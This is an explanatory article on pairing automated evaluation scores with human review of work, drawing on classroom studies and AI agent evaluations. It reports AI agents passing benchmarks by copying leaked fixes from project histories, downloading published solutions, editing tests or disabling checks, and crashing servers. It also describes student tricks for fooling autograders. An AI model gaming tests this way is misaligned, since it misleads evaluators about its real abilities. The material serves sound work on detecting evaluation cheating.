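# Combining outcome scores with inspection of work in AI capability evaluation

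## What do test scores and inspection of work each tell an evaluator?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or faulty programs to repair, and marks its answers. Usually a computer program does the marking and checks only the end result, such as whether the final number is right or whether the repaired program now runs as it should. This mark is called an outcome score. In an inspection of work, somebody reads the finished work, reads the record of how the system produced it, or questions its author, and then judges whether the work is good and whether it shows the ability the evaluator wanted to test. Teachers have had both kinds of evidence for decades, from machine-marked quizzes and from reading students' working.

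Outcome scores dominate AI evaluation because they are fast and cheap to produce, and the same submission usually gets the same mark each time. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmarks, the fixed task sets used to compare systems. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

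### Tasks, agents and graders

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in 2026, calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial. Evaluators run several trials because a model's output varies from run to run. The grader is the program or rule that turns a submission into a score. Some graders only compare the submitted answer with a key. For code, the grader usually runs unit tests, small programs that feed the submission chosen inputs and check what it returns. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none that passed before. A grader can also be a language model that follows a rubric, a set of written criteria for what to look for and how to mark it.

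An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, running in a loop with tools. It reads the instructions, takes an action such as searching the web or running a command, reads the result, and acts again until it submits something or reaches a limit on time or cost. This can take a few steps or thousands. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop is called the scaffold, and the score measures the model and scaffold together.

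The transcript is the full record of one such run: instructions, written reasoning, actions, tool results and final submission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cybersecurity and other tasks. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that many transcripts from one such exercise were as long as a novel. The outcome is separate from the transcript. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end its run by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

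### From a score to a claim

If an agent passes 60% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, that score describes its performance on those tasks, with that scaffold and that grader. A buyer or a regulator wants to know whether the agent can do this kind of work. To infer that from the score, an evaluator has to assume that the passes came from coding ability, that the failures came from a lack of it, and that the tasks resemble the work in question. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators often present inferences as measurements, and that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable means. They also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

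*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between inferring a system's capability from its score and further inferring that the system is useful in the real world or safe to deploy. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that even a well-supported claim about capability does not show that a benchmark result will hold in practice. Inspection bears most directly on the step from score to capability.

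*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint rulebook from the American research and professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Validity is a property of the interpretation, not the test, so evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that the same test can judge their teachers. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of what it should measure, as a coding benchmark does if nobody checks whether the code is readable. It can also fail because something irrelevant affects the scores, as when wordy questions make a mathematics test partly a test of reading.

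The *Standards* accept several kinds of evidence, including evidence about response processes, or how people reach their answers. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, suggest that interest in these processes is as old as the idea of validity. If a test claims to measure mathematical reasoning, it matters whether students reason about the problem or apply a memorised procedure that happens to fit these questions. Researchers find out by asking the students, keeping successive drafts, or recording response times and eye movements. AI evaluators should keep in mind the *Standards*' qualification that how a person reached the answer is not part of the argument when the claim is only that the person can get it right and there are several ways to do so.

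*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the idea to language models, using "response-process evidence" to mean evidence that a model produces its outputs through the processes the interpretation assumes. A model may agree with the questionnaire item "I worry about the future", but human anxiety involves an experience of time and a persisting self, and nobody has established either in current models. Claims about capability usually assume less than claims about anxiety, but "this agent can debug software" still implies that the agent found the fault itself and did not come across somebody else's repair.

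### Product review, process review and questioning

People who say that they "looked at the work" may have done any of three things.

Product review means reading the finished work and judging it. A reviewer of code can notice that it is unreadable, or that it breaks in a case the grader never tries. A reviewer of a proof can check whether each line follows from the one before. But the reviewer cannot see where the work came from. Software projects keep a history of every change, and if the history in the test environment includes the official fix, an agent can copy it. Even a careful reviewer cannot distinguish that copy from an identical fix the agent worked out itself.

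Process review means reading the record of how the work was done, such as an essay's version history or an agent's transcript. The copying is visible in the transcript, which includes the command that opened the project's history. Transcripts also show why many failures happened. As AISI points out, a pass rate gives the frequency of failure without the reason, and an agent may fail because it refused the task, struggled with a tool or ran into a bug in the test. But reviewers can only learn what the record contains. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a reviewer who lacks the full instructions cannot settle whether an agent broke them. A transcript also covers only the run, so it doesn't show what the model learned in training. And the model wrote the reasoning in the transcript, which may not be a complete account of how it reached the answer.

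Questioning means asking the author to explain the work, or to answer related questions about it. The classic cases come from physics teaching. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of 30 questions on Newton's mechanics, and in one of them a car pushes a truck at constant speed. The two vehicles exert equal forces on each other, as any two objects do. Some students chose that answer but told interviewers that the forces balance because the speed is constant, which is a rule about the forces on a single object and doesn't apply here. Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, turned interview findings like this into written subquestions, each on one underlying concept. They did not credit students with understanding if they got the main question right but a subquestion wrong. Such a test leaves only the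 chosen answer to inspect, so only further questions could have revealed the mistake.

Questioning gives only weak evidence of how a piece of work was done. A student may understand the topic and still have copied the answer, or may have solved the problem honestly but explain it badly. A language model's later explanation is also newly generated text. It is evidence of what the model can explain now, and an evaluator who wants to treat it as an account of the earlier run has to check it against the transcript.

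All three depend on a reviewer's judgement. How often reviewers give the same work the same mark (inter-rater reliability) is a separate question.

### When the score and the work disagree

Take the sum 26 ÷ 65. The answer key has 0.4, and the grader compares what the test taker types with the key.

| | Sound work | Unsound work |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | Writes 26/65, divides top and bottom by 13 to get 2/5, types 0.4 | Writes 26/65, crosses out the two sixes to get 2/5, types 0.4 (false pass) |
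| **Fail** | Writes 26/65, divides top and bottom by 13 to get 2/5, types 2/5, and the grader accepts only 0.4 (false failure) | Divides 65 by 26 and types 2.5 |

A false pass is a success recorded for work that does not show the intended ability or meet the intended standard. A false failure is a failure recorded for work that should have counted as a success. A false pass is harmful because the method behind it can fail on the next question. For example, crossing out the sixes in 36/65 gives 3/5, or 0.6, but the true value is about 0.55.

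Most of the literature uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", with slightly different meanings. *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes and Halloun, 1995) defines a false negative as a wrong answer from someone who does think like a Newtonian, perhaps chosen out of carelessness. Because that definition classifies people and the table classifies pieces of work, a careless slip counts in the table as a deserved failure, however much the person knows.

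Hestenes and Halloun also noticed that wrong answers are more informative than right ones. Blind guessing gets a five-choice question right one time in five, while interviews showed that a wrong answer nearly always reflected a real gap in understanding. One right answer is therefore weak evidence of understanding, but a run of related right answers is strong evidence, because luck and confused reasoning rarely produce one. AI evaluators can apply this reasoning only with care. If the same loophole or leaked answer file affects the whole benchmark, a hundred passes are no better evidence than one, and a broken tool can cause a wrong answer from an agent that has no gap.

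False passes are common when models solve mathematics problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correct answers with flawed reasoning across a range of models, datasets and methods of generating text. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers read one small model's solutions by hand and sorted the flaws. In one kind, the model finds x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but its final answer is still right because the question asks for the absolute value. In another, it divides by x without checking that x is not zero. The "miracle steps" of the title are solutions that go through disconnected or invalid steps and then produce the right number without deriving it. Some of these flaws are worse than others. A student might lose one mark for the missing check, whereas a miracle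 step raises the suspicion that the answer came from somewhere other than the working. Someone therefore has to set a standard for what counts as sound reasoning.

According to a NIST background page, what matters for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not whether the model understood that it was doing so. A reviewer can therefore record a false pass without accusing a model of dishonesty. It also means that the same work can be classified differently when the claim being evaluated changes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader failed it. That is a false failure if the claim is about serving customers, but a correct one if the claim is about applying the policy as the designers understood it.

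Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters, even though people outside the test pay for results. A benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, they say, and whether a success would survive a small change in scaffold or environment depends on how the agent achieved it. This is convincing for claims about future work, and the crossed-out sixes are a small example. It has less force where the result itself is what's wanted, since a correct proof is correct however its author found it. Anthropic takes a middle position. It usually prefers to grade the product, and it warns against graders that demand a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. But it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some transcripts. This is consistent, because a reviewer may need to know the route to interpret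 a mark that the grader awarded without considering it.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman (2025) distinguish two causes of false passes that are both called cheating. In what they call solution contamination, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for instance by disabling the checks inside a test.

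Contamination is access to a task's answer, and a shortcut solution is a submission that satisfies the grader without using the ability the task should measure. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the grader tries only the pairs (3, 8) and (5, 2). A function that returns 8 for the first pair, 5 for the second, and nothing for any other input will pass, but anyone who reads the code will see that it never compares the numbers. A contaminated submission can be excellent work even though it isn't the agent's own, so product review will find no fault in it.

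Contamination can also happen in two ways. A model may have learned the answer in training because the benchmark's questions and solutions were in its training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot access, in order to reduce this risk. An agent may also find the answer during the run. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of severity for agents that search the web. At the mildest level, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number. At the second, they include pages with context about the question that narrows the search. At the most severe, a page contains both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to look the answer up.

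When a model looks up an answer during the run, the transcript normally records the search and the page. But a model that learned the answer in training can write it down, perhaps with plausible working above it, without leaving any trace of where it came from. Blocking access to a website stops the model from finding the answer there, but doesn't remove what it has memorised.

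## What have teachers found by checking the work behind automated marks?

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old American pupil who was passing his mathematics tests using wrong rules. Benny's school used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which each pupil worked alone through a long sequence of small objectives and took tests along the way. A score of 80 to 85% let the pupil move on. A pupil who scored less did extra exercises on the missed items and then retook the test (Leatham and Winiecke, 2014, *The case of the Case of Benny*). Benny had used the programme since second grade. By sixth grade he was in a small group that had completed more units than the rest of the class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

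Erlwanger was visiting the class to help struggling pupils, and Benny did not seem to be one of them. But Benny was willing to talk, and they started with his current work.

### Benny's rules

Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, and Benny wrote 1.2. He had added the top and bottom numbers to get 12, then put in a decimal point. By the same method, 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all became 1.5, because each pair of numbers adds up to 15. (The correct values are 0.5, about 0.36 and 2.75.) Benny knew that his rule gave the same decimal for many different fractions, and this didn't bother him. He also used the rule backwards, so .5 could be 3/2 or any other fraction whose two numbers add up to 5.

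That rule gives the wrong answer for every one of these conversions, so it can't explain his marks. His rule for calculating with decimals explains more. He ignored the decimal points and worked with the digits as whole numbers. Then he counted the decimal places in the question and gave the answer the same number.

| Question | Digits as whole numbers | Decimal places in the question | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
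|---|---|---|---|---|
| .7 × .5 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 2 | .35 | .35 |
| .2 × .3 × .4 | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 | 3 | .024 | .024 |
| .3 + .4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 | .07 | .7 |
| 2 + .8 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 7.48 − 7 | 748 − 7 = 741 | 2 | 7.41 | .48 |

This is the standard school method for multiplication, where it always works because tenths multiplied by tenths make hundredths. It fails for addition because tenths added to tenths are still tenths. Benny would get full marks on a worksheet containing only multiplication, and his teacher would have no reason to worry. IPI divided mathematics into narrow objectives like this. Benny had also finished the unit on adding fractions with the same denominator, where his method of adding the numerators is correct. When the denominators differed, he sometimes added those too, so 2/1 + 1/2 came to 3/3, or 1.

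Benny failed a test if the teacher's aide marked fewer than 80% of his answers right. When that happened, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. He agreed with Erlwanger that this was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase".

The aide marked some of Benny's correct answers wrong because the answer key listed only one answer for each problem. If the key had 1/2 and Benny wrote 2/4, the aide marked it wrong, although Benny knew the two were equal. "They mark it wrong because they just go by the key," he complained. These were false failures, and his objection was sound.

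But he took the argument too far. He got 1.0 for 2 + .8 and 2 8/10 for 2 + 8/10, and he believed that these were the same answer in two forms and that the key accepted only one form each time. Because he had seen the aide reject correct answers, he could explain away the crosses on his incorrect ones, and he no longer took them as a sign that his mathematics was wrong.

### Why it took an interview

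Benny's teacher didn't know any of this because of how the class was run. The aide's job was to check answers against the key as fast as possible, and the marked papers went straight back to Benny. He spoke to his teacher only when he wanted a test, a new assignment or some help. His classmates were mostly working on other skills, so he didn't discuss mathematics with them either. In many of the exercises he only had to fill in a blank or circle an answer, so there was no working for anyone to read.

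If the teacher had read Benny's papers, she might have noticed that he gave 1.2 as the answer to 2/10 and known that something was wrong, but she would have learned nothing from his answer of .35 to .7 × .5, which is correct. Erlwanger found the rules by asking Benny how he decided where to put the decimal point and then changing the question, for instance from 4/11 to 11/4, without hinting at which answers were right. Benny explained the same methods repeatedly and didn't alter them under pressure, so Erlwanger rejected the idea that he was guessing or had forgotten earlier lessons.

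Benny's rules were also hard to change. Erlwanger visited him for 45 minutes twice a week for eight weeks, and after the first interviews used the visits to teach him decimals and fractions. Five weeks later Benny could turn 8/100 into .08, but he still added .3 and .4 to get .07. He also added 3/10 and 4/10 to get 7/10, and thought both answers were right because only one of the questions used decimals. A tape measure did start to trouble him, because it gave him a way to check an answer without the key. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew their heights totalled 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

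All of this concerns one boy in one programme. Leatham and Winiecke found 253 publications that cite the case, and a quarter of the citations use it to argue that correct answers do not imply understanding. They also note that some of these publications get its details wrong or generalise too far from it. Benny's case shows that a pupil can do well on automated marks for years with badly mistaken ideas, but larger studies are needed to measure how often this happens.

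### How often a right answer hides a wrong idea

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Pencil-and-Paper Tests for School Mathematics*, Clements and Ellerton (1995) tested 65 Year 8 students at three schools in New South Wales. Within three days, trained interviewers went through 16 of the questions with each student, eight of them short-answer and eight multiple-choice versions of the same problems. For every response, they recorded whether the student had no, some, or full understanding of the ideas involved.

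| Share of all responses | Short-answer | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, full understanding | 33.1% | 36.4% |
| Correct, no understanding | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Incorrect, full understanding | 15.2% | 11.9% |
| Incorrect, no understanding | 36.3% | 38.5% |

The remaining responses were blank or came from students with partial understanding. Clements and Ellerton conclude that about a quarter of responses gave a misleading picture of what the student understood. Of the short answers marked correct, about one in nine came from a student who did not understand the question's mathematics at all.

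The format of a question can make a large difference to how many students get it right without understanding. One pair of questions asked for the area of a trapezium. In the multiple-choice version, nine of the 65 students picked the right area from five options without any understanding. When students had to write the area themselves, nobody without understanding got it right.

Incorrect answers from students who understood were more common than correct answers from students who didn't. Some of these incorrect answers may have been careless slips rather than false failures like Benny's 2/4, and the figures don't separate the two. The interviewers settled their disagreements by discussion and sharpened their criteria as they went, so the final labels reflect a consensus rather than independent judgements.

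The rate was lower in a much larger collection of answers. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) analysed 20,964 responses from Eedi, an online mathematics platform where students answer questions and explain their answers in writing. Expert raters had labelled each response, and 343 (about 2%) were correct answers with flawed reasoning. The two studies used different questions and methods, and a student can write a short, acceptable explanation without understanding the idea that an interviewer would probe for. The gap between 2% and 4 or 5% is therefore weak evidence about whether students had changed.

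Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the 343 cases. One was (−8) − (−5). Some students worked out that 8 minus 5 is 3, noticed the negative signs, and wrote −3, which is correct. The same reasoning would wrongly give −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. The other question asked for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15, and students could reach 6 by a mechanical procedure without understanding proportion. Hardly anyone solved 2y = 24 correctly by flawed reasoning, because no common misunderstanding of equations leads to 12.

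Imran and Bulathwela checked whether the fault lay with procedural questions in general, which a memorised rule can answer. The odds of a correct answer with flawed reasoning were 5.6 times as high on procedural questions as on conceptual ones, but the ratio fell to 1.0 without the two troublesome questions. The problem was the particular numbers in those two questions. A test writer can find this problem before any student sees the test by working through the known mistakes, and can change the numbers if a mistake produces the right answer. Data from only 15 questions can't show how common this weakness is elsewhere, but the check takes little work and applies to any test with a fixed key.

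### Students who wrote programs for the grader

Unlike Benny, some programming students intended to deceive. In *Smart Like a Fox* (2019), Kratzke studied two first-semester Java courses at Lübeck University of Applied Sciences in Germany, one with 113 computer science students and one with 79 students of information technology and design. Both used the Virtual Programming Lab (VPL), an add-on to the Moodle teaching platform that compiles a student's program, runs tests on it and awards points.

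Kratzke became suspicious by chance, because an intermediate version of one submission contained a line that printed the settings of the computer running the tests, such as the Java installation directory and the user account. The line had nothing to do with the assignment, and the student had removed it from the final version. The student was evidently exploring how the grader worked. The system stored every version of every submission without the students' knowledge, so Kratzke could look for more cases. To avoid changing anyone's behaviour, Kratzke told neither the students nor the course tutors about the study, and students who cheated suffered no consequences.

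The courses produced 3,344 submissions, too many to read. Each week a script picked out a sample by six rules:

- the ten submissions that the student had sent for evaluation most often;
- the ten with the most saved versions;
- the ten with unusually low average points across all evaluations but full points at the end;
- submissions with an exceptional number of conditions and return statements (above the 95th percentile);
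- submissions containing commands that were unlikely to help with the assignment, such as one that stops the program or one that has a special meaning for VPL;
- ten more at random, to catch anything the other rules missed.

This produced 570 submissions to inspect by hand. Kratzke found four ways of getting points without doing the work, and illustrates them all with one small assignment. Students have to write a function, countChar, that takes a character and a piece of text and returns how many times the character occurs in the text, ignoring case. For "a" and "Abc" it should return 1, and for "!" and "!!!" it should return 3. An honest solution converts everything to lowercase, goes through the text one character at a time and counts the matches.

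#### Overfitting

Like the function that recognised only two pairs of numbers, an overfitted program lists the grader's own test cases instead of counting how often a character appears in a text. Kratzke's example returns 1 if the character is "a" and the text is "Abc", 3 if the character is "!" and the text is "!!!", and so on. For any other input, it returns 42.

Hiding the test cases would stop this, but students would then lose points without being told why, which Kratzke considers unfair. Limiting the number of return statements doesn't work, because students joined several cases into one long condition and returned the answer once. Kratzke proposes giving a substantial share of the points to randomised tests. For example, the grader might generate the text "bXxaB" during marking and test whether a program returns the number of x's. A program that counts them returns 2, while the list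 of memorised cases returns 42. Purely random text might seldom include the cases where beginners go wrong, so Kratzke recommends generating it from patterns that target expected mistakes, such as missing the last character.

#### Redirection

Randomised tests need a correct answer for each new input, which usually comes from running the teacher's own solution alongside the student's. This gives students another way to cheat. If a student misspells the function's name, say as countChars, the program doesn't compile, and the error message shows the line of the grader that failed. That line compares the student's function with another called Solution.countChar. Now that the student knows the name of the teacher's solution, they can submit a single line that calls it, and the grader will compare the teacher's solution with itself.

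Kratzke scanned submissions for such calls and awarded no points where they appeared. Running the student's program and the grader as separate processes would be a more thorough defence, but Kratzke knew of no testing framework that did so.

#### Evasion

Some assignments required a particular technique, such as writing countChar recursively, so that the function handles the first character and then calls itself on the rest of the text. In one submission, countChar instead called a second function, which had the same name but took an extra input and used an ordinary loop.

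This program counts correctly, so randomised tests won't catch the problem. It is still a false pass, because the assignment was meant to show that the student can use recursion. A teacher can catch it by reading the code or by using software to search for forbidden loops.

#### Injection

VPL reads the grade from the program's text output, where the grader prints a line in a set format. A student who looks up that format can make the submission print a line awarding 100 points, then stop the program before the real tests report anything. Kratzke countered this by forbidding the command that stops the program. The real grade is then always printed last, and VPL uses only the last one.

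### What the Java study can and cannot support

Kratzke counted 66 cases of overfitting, 31 of evasion, 6 of redirection and 2 of injection, but warns against drawing quantitative conclusions from them, so dividing these counts by 570 or by 3,344 would not give a reliable cheating rate. Five of the six rules deliberately looked for suspicious submissions, and the fourth rule was especially good at finding overfitting, which must have raised overfitting's share of the cases. Kratzke also added checks to the grader when new tricks came to light, so students had less chance to repeat them. Kratzke mentions that about 15% of students exploited the automatic grading, but the same caution applies because that number comes from the same search.

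The study shows that first-year students found these weaknesses in an established system within one semester. All four tricks can be recognised from the finished code alone. The version histories were useful mainly for deciding which programs to read, since the first three rules depend on those histories. They also preserved the exploratory line that the student had deleted, which is not visible in the final program.

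*Beyond Simple Input-Output Assessment Tasks* (2026) describes later courses in machine learning and operating systems that also use VPL. A separate tool, SAGE, scores each student's code by comparing it with the wording of the question, and the instructor uses the score to decide which submissions to inspect. The operating systems course relies heavily on SAGE for some exercises. The course also covers mutual exclusion, which means preventing two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. A program that runs the processes one after another could print the right output without implementing mutual exclusion, and a grader that compares outputs would pass it.

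### Tests for function, people for style

Human review can also be a planned part of every student's mark. *Teaching Programming at Scale* (Kaplan, Keim and colleagues, 2020) describes a first-semester Java course at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with about 1,000 students, around 500 of whom take the exam. The exam has two programming tasks, each requiring up to about 1,000 lines of code.

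The course divides the marking by what each method can judge. Automated tests, on average 50 for each final task, check whether the program meets the specification. Students can see some of these tests when they submit and must pass them for the submission to count. The rest, which cover unusual inputs and more advanced functions, stay hidden until marking is over. Graders then read the code and judge its style. They might find that a student has put the whole program into a single class, which makes it hard to understand and change but doesn't affect the output. Points for function and style are usually in the ratio 2 to 3, so most of the mark comes from the graders' review.

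At first the graders varied in how well they justified their deductions, and students couldn't always tell why they had lost points. The teachers wrote a tool that gives graders a button for each common fault. Pressing it marks the line, takes off a fixed number of points and inserts an explanation. Students lose points for some faults only after several occurrences, such as five badly chosen names, and they lose points for each type of fault only once. For anything unusual, the grader can write a comment and choose the deduction. Even with these aids, marking normally takes around 670 person-hours.

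Kaplan and colleagues believe that this makes marking fairer and reduces complaints. Their experience report describes a workable design but gives no evidence that the marks are accurate, because they didn't have two graders mark the same programs independently or compare the marks with any outside standard. Graders also can't tell from these tests and reviews whether students wrote their own programs, so the course uses a supervised written exercise and plagiarism software to check.

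### Experiments on combined feedback

Two randomised experiments have compared automated feedback with a combination of automated and human feedback. Neither tested whether the marks were right, so they are weaker evidence for combining scores with inspection than they first appear.

Kristiansen, Nicolajsen and Brabrand, in *Feedback on Student Programming Assignments* (2023), ran their study with 117 first-semester students at the IT University of Copenhagen. Everyone had about an hour for the same exercise, a version of FizzBuzz. The program prints the numbers from 1 upwards but replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". In this version the count also restarts whenever it reaches 100. One group of 39 students could ask two teaching assistants for help. Another 42 could upload their program as often as they liked to Kattis, a system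 that runs hidden tests and returns a brief verdict such as "incorrect" or "partially correct". The remaining 36 could use both.

| | Assistants only | Kattis only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose program passed all 14 tests | about 30% | 45% | over 60% |
| Median time spent | 51 min 29 s | 46 min 30 s | 34 min 21 s |
| Students with four or fewer style warnings | about 20% | about 30% | over 40% |

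The style warnings came from a program that looks for faults such as unused code. Students with both kinds of help did best on all three measures, and Kristiansen and colleagues conclude that the combination is superior. The lead over students who had only assistants was statistically significant, but the lead over students who had only Kattis could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence for adding an automated tool to human help, but much weaker evidence for adding people to an automated tool, which is the choice facing a course or an evaluator that already has a working grader.

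The first row is also biased, because Kattis supplied the final correctness score and two of the three groups had been able to try their programs on it beforehand. Of the students with only assistants, 16 passed no tests, and half of those submitted programs that didn't compile. Kristiansen and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the groups with access to Kattis.

They also asked students about the experience. Seventy per cent of the women who had only Kattis reported high frustration, and women in that group were significantly more likely than other women to say they had needed more help. Women generally preferred feedback from a person, while men had no clear preference. Only 25 women took part, so each comparison involves very few people. The answers also reflect how satisfied students were with the tool rather than whether it marked them correctly.

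The second experiment measured learning over a whole semester. In *Effects of Human vs. Automatic Feedback on Students' Understanding of AI Concepts*, Leite and Blanco (2020) randomly divided the 90 students in an introductory artificial intelligence course at Indiana University into two halves. For one half, a program checked each assignment for the logical steps of the required algorithm and reported which were missing. The other half generally received this report too, along with written comments from teaching assistants, who pointed to the exact code that caused a problem and suggested improvements in style.

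The students with human comments averaged 9.40 out of 10 on a quiz about one of the algorithms, against 8.74 for the others, and 4.94 against 3.17 on a difficult exam question. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance. On another exam question, the group with automated feedback did slightly better. Final course grades averaged 87.8% against 86.3%, and the quality of the code in the final projects was practically the same, although one group had received advice on style all semester. Leite and Blanco found a significant advantage in final grades among the middle half of each group, but they chose this comparison only after seeing the results and advise treating the finding as a suggestion.

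This experiment could not have revealed a difference in the accuracy of marks, because the teachers made sure that the distributions of marks on each programming assignment were virtually identical, to be fair to both halves of the class.

### When people and tests mark the same programs

In a study by Pieterse and Liebenberg, summarised by Kristiansen and colleagues, an automated system and human markers graded the same 77 programming assignments. The automated system gave more top marks and also many more very low ones. It gave 37 assignments a score of 30 or less, while human markers gave 6 assignments scores that low. Pieterse and Liebenberg judged the automated marks too unreliable for grading.

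Small slips probably explain part of the gap at the bottom. A missing bracket can stop a program from compiling, so that it fails every test, however good the rest of the code is. *Discovering Multiple Design Approaches in Programming Assignment Submissions* (2021) objects to marking beginners by tests alone for this reason, and argues that a human marker would allow for a silly mistake and perhaps give partial marks. It also points out that tests can pass incorrect programs, which could account for some of the extra top marks.

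The disagreement alone doesn't show which marks were right. Human markers can be too generous or miss faults that a test would catch, and they also disagree with one another. A zero for the program with the missing bracket is badly wrong as a measure of whether the student understands the algorithm, but it is the right mark if students have to deliver software that runs, as they do at Karlsruhe.

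## How does reading an AI agent's record expose shortcut solutions?

Benny's teacher saw only his answers, and Kratzke had the saved versions of each student's program. A reviewer of an AI agent usually has a fuller record, the transcript, and can often work out from it where the decisive part of a passing submission came from.

### Tracing a pass to its source

The reviewer first finds out how the task's designers expected an agent to solve it. Many benchmarks come with a reference solution, such as the fix that a project's programmers made. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, uses language models to review transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that these reviewers became significantly more reliable once they could compare transcripts with the intended solution.

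Next, the reviewer reads the agent's actions in order and looks for a step that isn't part of the intended solution, such as opening a file that contains the answer. If there is one, the reviewer checks whether the agent passed because of it.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, reproduce parts of a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a bug in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The agent searched the project's version history and found a later change that fixed the same bug. It checked that the code it was working on did not already include that change. It then read the change and made the same edit, with the same explanatory comment. Two programmers may well write the same line of code independently, but they will rarely explain it in the same words, so the matching comment and the order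 of events leave little doubt that the agent copied the fix.

Mohl and colleagues had people grade such cases from 0 to 3, and the Django run got a 3. A 0 means no evidence of a problem, and a 1 means ambiguous evidence. A 2 is a clear violation that doesn't seem to affect the result, while a 3 is a violation that changes whether the agent passes.

The difference between a 2 and a 3 matters because agents often try shortcuts that don't work. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. CAISI found that all five models whose runs it searched on that benchmark had made such edits, and none of the edits produced a pass. It also found that Claude Opus 4 had read later changes in a project's history, but never the change that fixed the bug it was asked to fix. These runs may reveal something about how the models behave, but they are no reason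 to take away a pass.

An agent can have legitimate reasons to read a project's history. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, instructs its reviewers to treat reading earlier changes as normal debugging and reading the future fix as a leak. Confusing the two was the most common source of false alarms.

In other cases, whether the agent took a shortcut depends on the task's purpose. One task in CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, required the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting graph. Mohl and colleagues describe a run in which the agent ran none of the scripts and copied the labels from the plotting code, where they were written out. That would be a sensible way to find a label, but the task was meant to test whether the agent could reproduce the computation, so the human reviewer gave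 this run a 3 as well.

An agent can also do much of the work itself and still pass only because of a leaked solution. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, audits 500 passes on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The model reviewer flagged 24 of them (4.8%), spread over only 10 tasks. In four of the flagged runs, the agent downloaded the benchmark's published solution. It then carried out the procedure instead of copying the final value, but it could not have done so without the download. In one of these runs, the agent had accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. A reviewer who looked only for copied answers would have missed all four.

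It helps to base these judgements on the agent's actions. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt to exploit the test only if the agent carried it out and the commands themselves show its purpose. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding, but the audit never requires it, because some models write down far more of their reasoning than others and would look worse if the audit relied on it.

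### CAISI's findings

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search through transcripts from its earlier evaluations. Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into solution contamination (leaked answers) and grader gaming (exploited gaps in the scoring).

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Passes due to cheating, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found published solutions on the web | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
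| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended weakness | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. The agent has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called a flag. Competitors have posted solutions to many of these puzzles online, and CAISI found three runs by GPT-5 and one by o3, an earlier OpenAI model, that passed with the help of these solutions.

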